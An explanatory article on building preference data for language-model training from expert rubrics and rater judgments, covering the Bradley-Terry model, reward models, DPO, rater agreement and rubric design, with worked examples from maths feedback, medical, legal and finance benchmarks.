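# Turning expert rubrics and rater judgments into preference data for training language models

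## What are rubrics, preference pairs and rater agreement?

Preference data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label on each pair that records which answer is better. Developers use them in the later stages of training a language model, once it can produce fluent text, to make some kinds of answer more likely and others less. The label often comes from a person's overall impression, but it can also come from a rubric, which is a written set of criteria for judging work. Examiners use rubrics to judge essays, and clinical supervisors use them to judge consultations. To label a pair with a rubric, a rater scores both answers on the criteria, and the answer with the higher score is labeled as better.

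For example, in *Improving the Validity of Automatically Generated Feedback via Reinforcement Learning*, Scarlatos, Smith and colleagues (2024) wrote five yes/no criteria for the short message that a pupil receives after choosing a wrong answer to a mathematics question. The message should make no incorrect statement, not give the answer away, suggest something that leads towards it, identify the pupil's actual error, and sound encouraging.

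One of their questions has Erica and Rebecca sharing marbles in the ratio 1/4 : 6/8 and asks how Erica's share compares with Rebecca's. The right answer is "a third as many", since 6/8 is 3/4. The wrong answer is "twice as many". A teacher explained that the denominator has doubled but neither fraction is double the other, and suggested simplifying 6/8 before comparing. A language model's message began with praise and gave away the answer by stating that 1/4 is a third of 3/4. It then multiplied 3/4 by 3, got 9, concluded that Erica has 9 marbles, and ended with more praise.

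On a plain reading of the criteria, the teacher's message meets all five except the encouraging tone, which is the only one the model's message meets. A training program receives only the question with the pupil's answer, the two messages, and a label marking the teacher's message as better.

### Rubrics, raters and judge models

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric for language models as a set of criteria written in ordinary language and explicitly related to one another. Each criterion covers something separate, and a rater can check it independently and get a reproducible result. Educators often reserve the word for criteria that describe the work at each level of quality, and call a list of yes/no items a checklist. Research on language models uses "rubric" for both.

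With a holistic rubric, the rater makes one overall judgment. With an analytic rubric, the rater judges each criterion separately, which takes longer but records where the answer fell short. Chen and colleagues add a third type, the atomic rubric, in which every criterion is a yes/no question. The five maths criteria form an atomic rubric.

Those five criteria also form a general rubric, because they fit any wrong answer to any question. A task-specific rubric for the marbles question would have a line such as "points out that the pupil compared only the denominators, 4 and 8". This leaves less to the rater's interpretation, but somebody has to write a new rubric for every prompt. Lawyers wrote one for each task in BigLaw Bench, a set of legal tasks compiled by the company Harvey. According to *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), some criteria in these rubrics add points for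 structure, style and substance, and others subtract points for invented or irrelevant material.

A rater is a person who scores or compares answers. A judge model is a language model that does the same work from written instructions. In the maths project, the judge model was GPT-4. It received the question, the solution, the pupil's answer and the feedback message, then gave a short explanation followed by a yes or no for each criterion. One question asked for 36 hours as a fraction of a week in its simplest form, and the feedback message was only that the pupil's fraction was simplified "but not fully". GPT-4 judged that the message was correct, did not reveal the answer and correctly identified the error, but offered no suggestion or encouragement, so it met three of the five criteria.

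Raters and judge models can also compare two answers side by side without a rubric. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reprints a widely used instruction for judge models that make such comparisons. Under this instruction, the model must consider factors such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, disregard the order and length of the answers, and then choose A, B or a tie.

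Both routes produce a preference pair, but they keep different information. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that you can add up the criterion judgments for two answers to find the winner, but you can't tell which criteria an answer met just from knowing that it won.

### The Bradley-Terry model and the reward model

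To learn from pairs, a program needs some assumption about how labels arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952 and which also underlies chess ratings. It gives every answer a single number, its reward, and makes the probability that answer A beats answer B depend only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

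Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Suppose the teacher's message about the marbles has a reward of 2.0 and the model's message has a reward of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, so the teacher's message should win about 82 comparisons in 100. It should win 50 if the rewards were equal, and about 95 if its reward were 3 points higher than the model's.

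Adding 10 to both rewards would change none of these figures. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, notes that the zero point is therefore arbitrary for each prompt. The pairs alone give no basis for comparing a reward on one question with a reward on another. Giving each response a single reward also rules out a circle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, although a group of raters who weigh accuracy, brevity and warmth differently can produce one. The 82% could mean that 82 raters in 100 choose the teacher's message every time, or that each rater wavers and chooses it 82% of the time, and the formula is the same in both cases.

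In practice nobody knows the rewards, and the program has to estimate them from the labels. It does this with a reward model, a model that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out one number. Developers usually build it from an existing language model by adding a small layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of the answer into that number. They then show it the pairs and adjust it to reduce the following loss, a measure of error:

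$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

If the reward model gives 2.0 to the chosen message and 0.5 to the rejected one, the loss is about 0.20. If the scores are reversed, the loss is about 1.70, and the correction to the model is more than four times as strong. Over many pairs, this amounts to logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes/no outcomes, on differences in reward. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers most often train on the data only once, because with further passes the model tends to fit the particular pairs too closely.

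The finished reward model can score answers that no rater has seen. The classic way to train a language model with these scores is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model's scores are reliable only for answers similar to those it was trained on.

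### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced DPO, a method that needs no separate reward model. It starts from the same goal, a high reward less a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Mathematicians already knew which language model best meets that goal for any given reward. Its probability for each answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

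Rafailov and colleagues turned this relation around. If a reward determines the best model, then a model also determines the reward for which it is best. That reward equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become since the start, plus a term from the rescaling. The rescaling term would be very expensive to compute, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels, and what remains is a loss that a program can compute from the language model itself:

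$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_D\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \quad \text{where } g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the better answer (the winner) and $y_l$ the worse one (the loser).
- $D$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over it.
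- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. The letter $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage.
- $g(y)$ is the logarithm of how much more probable answer $y$ has become since the start. It is negative if the answer has become less probable.
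- $\beta$ is a positive number that the developer picks. A larger value keeps the trained model closer to the reference.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

At the start the two models are identical, so $g$ is 0 for both answers and the loss for a pair is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the teacher's message and halves that of the other one. With $\beta = 0.5$, the value that Scarlatos and colleagues used, the expression inside $\sigma$ rises to about 0.69, the implied chance that the teacher's message wins rises to two thirds, and the loss falls to about 0.41. Each update raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, and training gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

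The loss is the same if the better message becomes half as probable as before and the worse one an eighth as probable, because the formula uses only the ratio between the two changes. DPO therefore trains a model to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one, which does not guarantee that the model will write the better one more often.

Neither loss includes the criteria, so the rubric affects training only through the choice of $y_w$ and $y_l$. Developers build pairs for DPO from rubric scores. For example, *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) has the model write eight answers to each prompt and pairs the highest-scoring complete answer with the lowest-scoring one if the score gap is large enough.

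### Agreement, reliability and validity

The result of training therefore depends on the labels, and three terms describe their quality. Agreement is how often independent raters give the same judgment on the same item, or how close their judgments are. Reliability is how consistent a measurement would be with other raters or at another time. Validity is how well a measurement captures the quality its users want to measure.

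Raters can agree with each other and still be wrong. Another question in the maths project concerns a jacket with 20% off and a further 10% off the reduced price for loyalty card holders. The total reduction is 28%, and the pupil's wrong answer was 8%. The feedback message said the pupil's mistake was adding the two discounts, but that would have given 30%. GPT-4, as judge model, passed the message as free of incorrect statements. Suppose two human raters also pass it, because adding discounts is a familiar mistake and neither checks the sum. They would agree perfectly, and if they and most of their colleagues would give the same verdict next month, the judgment would be reliable as well as false. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, and Yang and colleagues note more generally that raters may converge on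 surface cues that are only loosely connected to quality.

Poor reliability limits validity, because a judgment that changes with every rater and every occasion cannot track quality closely.

Agreement also depends on whether one compares raters' scores or their preferences. A strict rater might give two messages 2 and 3 points out of 5, while a lenient one gives them 4 and 5. Their scores differ, but both prefer the second message, so they produce the same preference pair. Statistics such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, measure how closely raters match on the chosen type of judgment, not whether they are right.

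### From criteria to a trained model

The process turns criteria into judgments, judgments into scores, scores into pairs, and pairs into a trained model. Information can be lost at every step, and some is lost in writing the criteria, before any rater starts work, because experienced teachers recognise good feedback partly by features they would struggle to list. For example, none of the five criteria covers whether a twelve-year-old would follow the explanation, so a message can meet all five and still confuse the pupil.

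Criteria have to be worded so that raters understand them as the author intended, since raters may read them differently. "Encouraging" might mean that a message must include praise, or only that it must not include reproach. Raters also show what psychologists call the halo effect, in which their general impression of a message influences their judgment on each criterion, so they answer yes for a likeable message on criteria it does not meet.

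Adding the judgments into a single score hides which criteria an answer met. A message that misidentifies the error and one that only sounds flat can both score four out of five. A rubric can prevent this by giving some criteria more weight or by making one a gate, which sets the whole score to zero if the answer fails it. Choosing the weights also involves judging what matters, and rubric writers often give the weights less thought than the criteria.

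Turning scores into pairs discards the size of the difference. Scores of five and four produce the same labels, "better" and "worse", as scores of five and zero, and equal scores usually produce no pair. It also discards the absolute level, so the program treats the better of two poor messages just as it treats a winner that met every criterion.

The last step loses the reason for the label. Training can strengthen any feature that tends to separate the better answers from the worse ones, whether or not it appears in the rubric. If the teachers' messages are nearly always the shorter ones, "shorter is better" fits the labels about as well as "identifies the error" does, and the pairs don't show which of the two the model should learn. The choice of rejected answers matters for the same reason. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that obviously bad rejected answers may teach coarse preferences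 about format but not subtle truthfulness. If every rejected message were as far off as the one about nine marbles, the pairs would give a model little help with the jacket question, where the message reads well and only the arithmetic shows that it is wrong.

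## How is a domain rubric written so that it can label training data?

One badly worded criterion can reverse the label on a preference pair derived from a rubric. Examiners have long faced the same problem, and research on marking gives some idea of how much written criteria help.

### What research on marking found

Experienced markers differ widely when they have no scheme for awarding points. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (Nagl, 2026) describes a German study in which 15 or 16 markers graded each of 15 law scripts. They had a model solution but no point scheme, and the highest and lowest grades for a script differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale from 0 to 18. In another German mock exam, the spread was 5.25 points among markers without a grading scheme and 2.94 among markers with one.

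In the educational studies that Nagl reviews, rubrics raise agreement between markers most when they are analytic, written for a single task, and accompanied by sample answers or marker training. But markers who share a rubric still vary in strictness and interpret the same criterion differently. In law, shared criteria did not make marking consistent where markers did not meet to compare grades.

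Qualities such as persuasiveness and sound judgment may also be hard to capture in criteria fixed in advance, and an expert can recognise a good solution that no marking scheme covers. Under German examination law, a marker may not treat a defensible, consistently argued solution as wrong just because it departs from the model solution. A program that applies a rubric to thousands of answers cannot make allowances for good solutions the rubric leaves out, so the rubric's author has to think of them beforehand.

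### Who writes the criteria and who reviews them

The largest medical example is HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI published in 2025 for testing language models. According to Chen and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation.

For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 professionals to do similar work in law and finance. The expert who contributed a task also wrote its rubric of 10 to 30 criteria. A second expert reviewed and edited the rubric, and a program checked its wording against a set of rules. Finally, an expert who had not written the task judged each criterion, and these reviewers accepted 93.9% of the criteria as accurate, relevant and well constructed. Applying the criteria consistently was harder. When pairs of experts used them to grade the same answers on 101 tasks, their agreement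 gave a kappa of only 0.59.

Expert time is the main constraint on writing domain rubrics. Nagl cites a Chinese legal benchmark in which each task and its rubric took about three hours of expert time. To reduce the expert time needed, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write rubrics for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, using a reference answer for each question.

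One of the science questions shows why someone should still review the rubric a model writes. It asks about the solubility of boric acid and how "immulcifiers" could affect it. Chemistry has no such term, and the word looks like a misspelling of "emulsifiers". The model copied it into the rubric, which gives 4 points for explaining how immulcifiers change solubility. An answer can earn all 4 by inventing an explanation but gets none of them for pointing out the mistake. A chemist reviewing the rubric would correct the question and rewrite the criterion as "explains that an emulsifier keeps two liquids mixed that would otherwise separate".

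### One requirement per criterion

PRBench requires each criterion to be atomic, meaning that it tests exactly one thing. If a criterion tests two things, raters who agree about what an answer contains can still disagree about whether it should pass when it meets only one of them.

*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a HealthBench rubric for a message about a haemophilia patient with a severe joint bleed. The patient's blood pressure was still falling after doctors had replaced the missing clotting factor. One criterion gives 8 points if the answer recommends factor replacement and states a specific dose. The tested answer recommended it without a dose and got 0, the same as an answer that never mentioned the treatment. A rubric writer can fix this by splitting the criterion into two, "recommends further factor replacement" and "gives a specific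 dose", and dividing the points between them.

Even PRBench's sample rubrics break the rule. One finance question asks how a bank could keep enough easily sold assets to meet its obligations during a market shock. One criterion, worth 10 points, requires the answer to name all four listed steps, so an answer that names three earns none of those points. Two of the steps, secured borrowing and better collateral, also earn points under separate criteria. It would be better to give each step one criterion and delete the duplicates. Another criterion in the same rubric asks for at least two tactics from a list of six, which is reasonable because competent bankers might choose different ones.

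Criteria can overlap even when each tests only one thing. In PRBench's sample legal question, police in New Hampshire arrested a man for filming an officer. Three criteria, worth 8 points each, credit the argument that the officer could not expect privacy. The first applies this argument to being in public, the second to being inside the house, and the third to both. An answer that makes the argument for both places could earn all 24 points and outscore an answer that makes two different arguments worth 8 points each. Keeping only the third criterion would prevent this.

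Nagl notes that splitting a rubric into ever smaller items doesn't always improve agreement, and suggests one step for each thing the candidate should do, with a few yes/no requirements in each step.

### Whether a rater can judge it from the answer alone

The PRBench rubric names the case a response should cite, *Glik v. Cunniffe*, with its reference and year, so a rater with no legal training can check for it. If the criterion said only "cites the leading case on recording the police," the rater would have to look up the case. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point in its instructions to the models that wrote its medical criteria. The instructions give "The response is comprehensive" as a bad example. The good example requires the answer to explain that the body converts tryptophan to serotonin and then to melatonin.

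Some criteria can't be judged from the answer. For example, a rater can't see whether "the author consulted current guidelines," because that happened before the writing, but can see whether the answer "names the guideline and its year."

When a criterion states the facts, its author needs the expertise instead of the rater, and the author's mistakes affect the scoring of every answer to that question. Such a criterion can also be too narrow, since a lawyer might make the same argument by citing a different decision. Nagl recommends crediting the argument instead of the result alone, and writing separate criteria for each defensible argument. The *Glik* criterion could accept "*Glik* or another binding decision that protects filming the police in public", although the rater would then need a list of such decisions.

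Precise wording doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. Zhu and colleagues used a rubric that required a final radiation dose rate of 2.14 mrem per hour. One answer got as far as 2.136 but then multiplied it by 3,600, as if it were a rate per second, and gave 7,690 as the result. The judge model still passed the answer on all seven criteria.

### Yes/no or graded levels

HealthBench, PRBench and *Rubrics as Rewards* all use yes/no criteria. Nagl reports that yes/no verdicts agree more than partial-credit scores do, but adds that this is partly because coarser labels discard information.

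"Quality of the safety advice, 0 to 5" is a poor graded criterion because it doesn't define the difference between a 3 and a 4. The rubric's author can describe each level or replace the scale with yes/no criteria such as "names a warning sign" and "says when to seek emergency care". A graded scale makes sense when differences in degree matter and the author can describe them.

A yes/no criterion fails both an answer that omits a drug dose and one that gives the wrong dose. Zhu and colleagues distinguish the two by using three verdicts: correct (+1), missing (0) and wrong (−1). Suppose one answer gets two of three criteria right and one wrong, while another gets one right and omits the other two. The first answer wins 2 to 1 with yes/no scoring, but both score 1 with three verdicts. The rubric writer doesn't have to predict particular errors, because the rater only needs to know the correct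 content. If the first answer's error is dangerous, a score of 1 may still be too high, and such cases need a larger penalty.

### Positive and negative points

HealthBench and PRBench both allow points from −10 to +10, with positive points for something the answer should contain and negative points for a fault. The haemophilia rubric has these four criteria:

- The answer tells the user to call for help within the first one or two sentences (+10).
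- It fails to direct the user to emergency help (−10).
- It mentions giving fluids to support blood pressure (+7).
- It recommends factor replacement with a specific dose (+8).

The answer under test never told the user to call for help, but it did mention fluids, so it scored −10 + 7 = −3 out of a possible 25. The first two criteria together form a three-level scale that gives +10 for advice to call for help early in the answer, 0 for mentioning it late, and −10 for leaving it out. Leaving out this advice instead of giving it early lowers the score by 20 points, more than the 15 points available from the other two criteria combined. That weighting may be right for a life-threatening bleed, but a rubric author who reads the criteria separately could easily miss it.

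The second line also has a wording problem, because the rater has to answer "yes" when something is absent. Akyürek and colleagues require every criterion, positive or negative, to describe something present in the answer.

*Rubrics as Rewards* shows what can go wrong without this rule. Its "pitfall" criteria usually carry −1 or −2 points and should describe a mistake. But one pitfall in the boric acid rubric states that the answer "must not incorrectly assume" that certain values for ionic compounds determine the acid's solubility. A grader who reads this criterion literally will mark it as met when an answer avoids the mistake, and the answer will lose a point.

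In one of their scoring methods, Gunjal and colleagues gave pitfalls a positive weight, assuming that every pitfall describes good behaviour. This makes a different criterion fail. A medical rubric in the same collection has the pitfall "Does not mention the risks" of correcting a patient's blood acidity too fast, so an answer would gain credit for leaving the warning out. Both criteria become clear when they name something visible in the answer, such as "applies values for ionic compounds to boric acid" with negative points and "warns against correcting the acidity too fast" with positive points.

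The sign of a criterion makes no difference to preference pairs. If only one answer contains the warning, the score gap is 1 point whether the rubric adds a point for the warning or subtracts one for its absence, so the author can choose whichever wording raters are less likely to misread.

Zhu and colleagues had a model look for negatively worded criteria that an answer can meet by leaving something out, such as "does not mention antibiotics". They told it to keep a criterion requiring the answer to state that bupropion, an antidepressant, is unsafe for patients with eating disorders. The content of that criterion is negative, but an answer has to include the fact to pass.

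### Weights and gates

Akyürek and colleagues had their experts choose a level of importance first and a number second, to make the weights more consistent. They used six levels:

| Level | Points | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Critically important | +8 to +10 | The answer is inadequate without it |
| Important | +4 to +7 | Adds real depth or accuracy, but an answer can be acceptable without it |
| Slightly important | +1 to +3 | A useful extra |
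| Slightly detrimental | −1 to −3 | A minor flaw or digression |
| Detrimental | −4 to −7 | A significant error in an answer that is still broadly valid |
| Critically detrimental | −8 to −10 | Makes the answer invalid, harmful or unethical |

*Rubrics as Rewards* sorts criteria into four categories. When the program adds up the criteria, it gives essential ones a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. These weights may matter less than the choice of criteria. A model that Gunjal and colleagues trained without the categories scored 38.8% on HealthBench questions, compared with 37.2% with them and 34.9% with essential criteria alone.

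For a single pair, though, the rubric's weights can decide the label. The blood acidity rubric is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a patient should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 mEq (a unit for amounts of dissolved salts), but the reference answer recommends about 150 mEq because correcting the acidity fully at once is risky. The rubric gives 5 points for the formula, 5 for the safe dose, and 3 for using the patient's weight and blood values, which are given in the question.

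Suppose one answer gives only a dose, "about 150 mEq over the first four hours". It gets 5 points for the safe dose and loses 1 for not mentioning the risks of correcting the acidity too fast, so it scores 4. Another answer works through the formula with all the patient's values and recommends the full 780 mEq, also without a warning. It scores 5 + 3 − 1 = 7, so the dangerous answer becomes the preferred one. Repeating the patient's values deserves perhaps 1 point, but even then the dangerous answer scores higher, 5 to 4.

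Under the rubric's instructions, an answer that fails an essential criterion is invalid, yet in a weighted sum, points from other criteria can make up for the failure. A gate prevents this by setting the answer's score to zero. With a gate against recommending the full dose within four hours, the short answer wins 4 to 0.

Nagl describes a real case of the same kind, from a Polish study of an exam for a public-procurement appeals board. A judge model, given the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis, scored three judgments written by language models at 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examiners had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. Nobody tested whether a gate would have caught these errors, and Nagl notes that examiners disagree about which errors should fail a candidate outright.

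A gate also magnifies any mistake the rater makes, so its wording has to be especially clear. "Contains no serious errors" is a bad gate because each rater has to decide what counts as serious. "Recommends the full 780 mEq within the first four hours" is better because raters are unlikely to disagree about whether a response does that.

### General or task-specific scope

Gunjal and colleagues also tried four general criteria for every question, covering correctness, completeness, concision and practical usefulness. "Contains correct information" fits any medical question, but a rater who doesn't know the safe dose of bicarbonate can't apply it. The task-specific criterion includes the dose, as in "recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours". The models they trained with the general criteria were weaker than those they trained with task-specific rubrics.

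General criteria can work when something else, such as a reference solution, supplies the facts. In one German study that Nagl reviews, models graded criminal-law solutions with neither a rubric nor a sample solution, and their grades barely correlated with human markers' grades. In another, a judge model with ten general criteria and a reference solution reached a correlation of 0.76. The two studies used different scripts and models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

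A rubric can combine task-specific and general criteria. Zhu and colleagues use up to ten task-specific criteria per question and add two general ones, for factual correctness and appropriateness. The general criteria can catch errors that the rubric's writer didn't foresee.

### An expert review of machine-written criteria

Zhu and colleagues also tested how good machine-written criteria are. In their method, three language models independently propose 20 to 30 criteria for a medical question. Another model removes the faulty ones, groups those that mean the same thing, and keeps a criterion only if all three models proposed it.

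Two medical experts compared these consensus criteria with criteria from a single model, without knowing which was which. The comparison covered 17 questions, with 136 criteria of each kind. Each expert separately judged whether each criterion was medically valid, tested one thing, was clinically relevant, and added something new to its rubric. The table gives the percentage that passed, with expert A's figure before expert B's.

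| Property | Single model (A / B) | Consensus (A / B) |
|---|---|---|
| Medically valid | 98.5 / 98.5 | 100 / 100 |
| Tests one thing | 88.2 / 89.0 | 83.1 / 86.0 |
| Clinically relevant | 86.8 / 86.0 | 99.3 / 99.3 |
| Adds something new | 97.8 / 93.4 | 95.6 / 90.4 |
| All four | 76.5 / 72.8 | 79.4 / 78.7 |

Only the improvement in relevance is clearly larger than chance would explain. About a fifth of the consensus criteria still failed on at least one property, most often because they tested more than one thing. For each property, the experts gave the same verdict on at least 90% of criteria, but the kappas were only 0.36 to 0.57, partly because nearly every criterion passed.

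The review's sample was small, but a larger gap is that the experts judged only the existing criteria, not whether an important one was missing. The consensus rule makes omissions more likely because it drops any point that only one or two of the models included. The study also didn't include criteria written by physicians, so it can't show how close the models' criteria came to theirs.

### The criteria or the official answer

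A marking scheme often contains both criteria and an official answer. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested which of them judge models depend on, using 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Two language models, each at three levels of reasoning effort, wrote six sets of answers, and the same six configurations then graded all of them. As checks, Lin added a blank answer sheet, which always scored zero, and a sheet of official answers, which averaged 99% of full marks.

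Lin then repeated the grading twice for the 12 questions with the more detailed criteria, first without the criteria but with the official answer where there was one, and then with neither. Reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers and not from the judges, was 0.880 with the full scheme and 0.888 without the criteria. Without the criteria or the official answers, it fell to 0.628, and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks. The judges could still tell good answers from poor ones on a mathematics question they could solve themselves, but on questions they could only check against the official answer, the spread between the six writers' scores shrank to about a third of what it had been.

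This suggests that the official answer accounted for nearly all of the effect, but the evidence is limited. Three of the 12 questions were essays with no official answer, and on these the judges gave all six writers almost the same mark in every condition, even on a 26-level scale. No human marked any of the answers, so the study shows that the judges agreed with one another but not whether an examiner would agree with them.

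Nagl's study with human markers suggests the opposite. On German law exams, a grading scheme brought GPT-5's grades closer to the human grades than a sample solution did, and using both brought them closest, but the same additions made GPT-5.1 worse. The type of question may explain why this differs from Lin's result. A legal case can have several defensible solutions, and a sample solution shows only one, whereas many of Lin's questions had a definite answer.

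When a question has a definite answer, it is safest to write the content of that answer into the criteria, as the bicarbonate rubric does with the dose. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics drafted from a reference answer also trained better models than rubrics drafted without one. When there is no definite answer, as with essays, the grader has only the criteria to judge by, and Lin's essay results give little reason to think that adding more levels alone will help.

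## How are rubric scores turned into preference pairs?

A finished rubric doesn't settle which answers to compare, how to add up the verdicts, or which pairs to train on. Most projects work through these steps:

1. Collect several answers to each prompt.
2. Judge every answer on every criterion.
3. Combine each answer's verdicts into one score.
4. Pair up answers to the same prompt, with the higher-scoring one as the winner.
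5. Drop pairs that are likely to teach little, or to teach the wrong thing.
6. Have people check a sample of the verdicts and the pairs.

The answers can come from the model the developer is about to train, so that the pairs show that model's mistakes. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) samples 32 answers from its model for each question about an image. Other projects mix answers from people and several models to get a wider range of quality.

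In *Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data*, Gallego (2025) reversed the procedure by asking two models to write answers that would earn a given score on a rubric. A separate judge model gave their answers average scores of 14 and 23 out of 100 when the request was for a low score, and 96 and 98 when it was for an extremely high one. Each pair appears twice in the training data, once with an instruction that calls for the high-scoring style and once with one that calls for the low-scoring style, and the answer that fits the instruction is labeled as preferred. The labels come from the requested scores, not from scoring the finished answers, so a label is wrong whenever a model fails to write the kind of answer requested.

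### From verdicts to a score

The usual formula, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) sets out, is a weighted sum:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if criterion $i$ applies to the answer and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_i$ is the criterion's weight, which is negative for a fault. The denominator is the highest total an answer can reach, so a perfect answer scores 1. The program sets negative scores to 0.

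The division matters when a developer applies one minimum score gap to every prompt, since a rubric with 30 criteria would otherwise produce larger gaps than a rubric with 10. The division never changes which answer wins, because both answers to a prompt are scored with the same rubric.

Raising negative scores to 0 can remove pairs. The answer about the haemophilia patient scored −3 out of 25, or −0.12. An answer that also left out the fluids would score −10, or −0.4. Both become 0, so the two answers tie and produce no pair, although the first is better.

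This formula has no gate. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents on banking tasks, adds one and uses only positive weights:

$$S = G \cdot \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

$G$ is 1 if the answer meets every mandatory criterion and 0 if it fails any. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a slightly more lenient gate for judges that give partial credit. An answer's score drops to zero if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two.

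Adding up verdicts also ignores the connections between criteria. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) objects that a flat sum treats the rubric as an unordered checklist. Suppose one criterion requires the right dose and another requires the reasoning behind it. A judge may give credit for reasoning that supports a wrong dose, and the sum will count that credit in full.

Graded scores create another problem, because criteria with equal weights can still have unequal influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge model may separate good from bad answers more widely on one criterion than on another. Suppose a judge gives a right answer 80 for accuracy and a wrong one 60, but gives a friendly answer 90 for tone and a flat one 30. With equal weights, the friendly wrong answer beats the flat right one by 150 points to 110, whereas the two would tie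 with yes/no verdicts.

### A worked case: feedback on wrong maths answers

Scarlatos and colleagues used 1,418 multiple-choice questions from Eedi, an online maths platform. Each question had three wrong options, and teachers had written a feedback message for each. Language models wrote three more messages for each wrong option, giving four to compare. The model-written messages were often flawed, which was useful because four good messages would have produced few pairs.

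GPT-4 judged about 10,000 of the training messages on the five criteria. It was more accurate when the prompt asked whether a message contained an incorrect statement, or revealed the answer, than when the prompt asked whether the message avoided these faults. The program therefore asked about the fault and reversed the reply. It then computed the score:

$$\text{score} = c \times \frac{c + n + s + d + p}{5}$$

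Each message is rated 1 or 0 on five criteria: correctness ($c$), not revealing the answer ($n$), suggestion ($s$), diagnosis of the error ($d$), and positive tone ($p$). The score is the share of criteria met, multiplied by $c$, so a message with a false statement scores 0 and a correct one scores between 0.2 and 1.0.

Four messages make six possible pairs. If they score 1.0, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, the last two tie. The program drops that pair and keeps the other five, with the higher-scoring message preferred in each.

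Scarlatos and colleagues then added pairs that needed no scoring. For each wrong answer, they paired the teacher's message with the messages teachers had written for the question's other two wrong answers, and with one message from a random question. They always labeled the matching message as preferred. In the example of the jacket with 20% off and then a further 10% off, "You have added the two discounts" is good feedback for a pupil who chose 30% and bad feedback for one who chose 8%. Two messages from the same question both come from teachers and use the same numbers, so the main difference the model can learn from is whether the message fits the error.

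The researchers trained Llama 2, a small open model, in several ways. They then had GPT-4 judge the messages Llama 2 wrote for 852 wrong answers it hadn't seen in training. The table gives the share of messages that met each criterion, followed by the average score.

| Source of messages | Correct | Not revealing | Suggestion | Diagnosis | Positive | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with instructions only | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
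| After supervised training on teachers' messages | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| After DPO on scored pairs | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| After DPO on scored and mismatched pairs | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Teachers | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.73 |

Supervised training to imitate the teachers' messages left the average score at 0.49, and DPO on all the pairs raised it to 0.71. The mismatched pairs improved correctness and diagnosis, as they should. Tone got worse, perhaps because the winner in every mismatched pair is a teacher's message and teachers were often blunt.

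The final model's score is close to the teachers' 0.73, but a school would probably not consider their messages equally good. The teachers, who didn't know the rubric when they wrote, lost points for offering no suggestion or encouragement. The model nearly always offered a suggestion, but 23% of its messages contained a false or irrelevant statement, compared with 9% of the teachers'.

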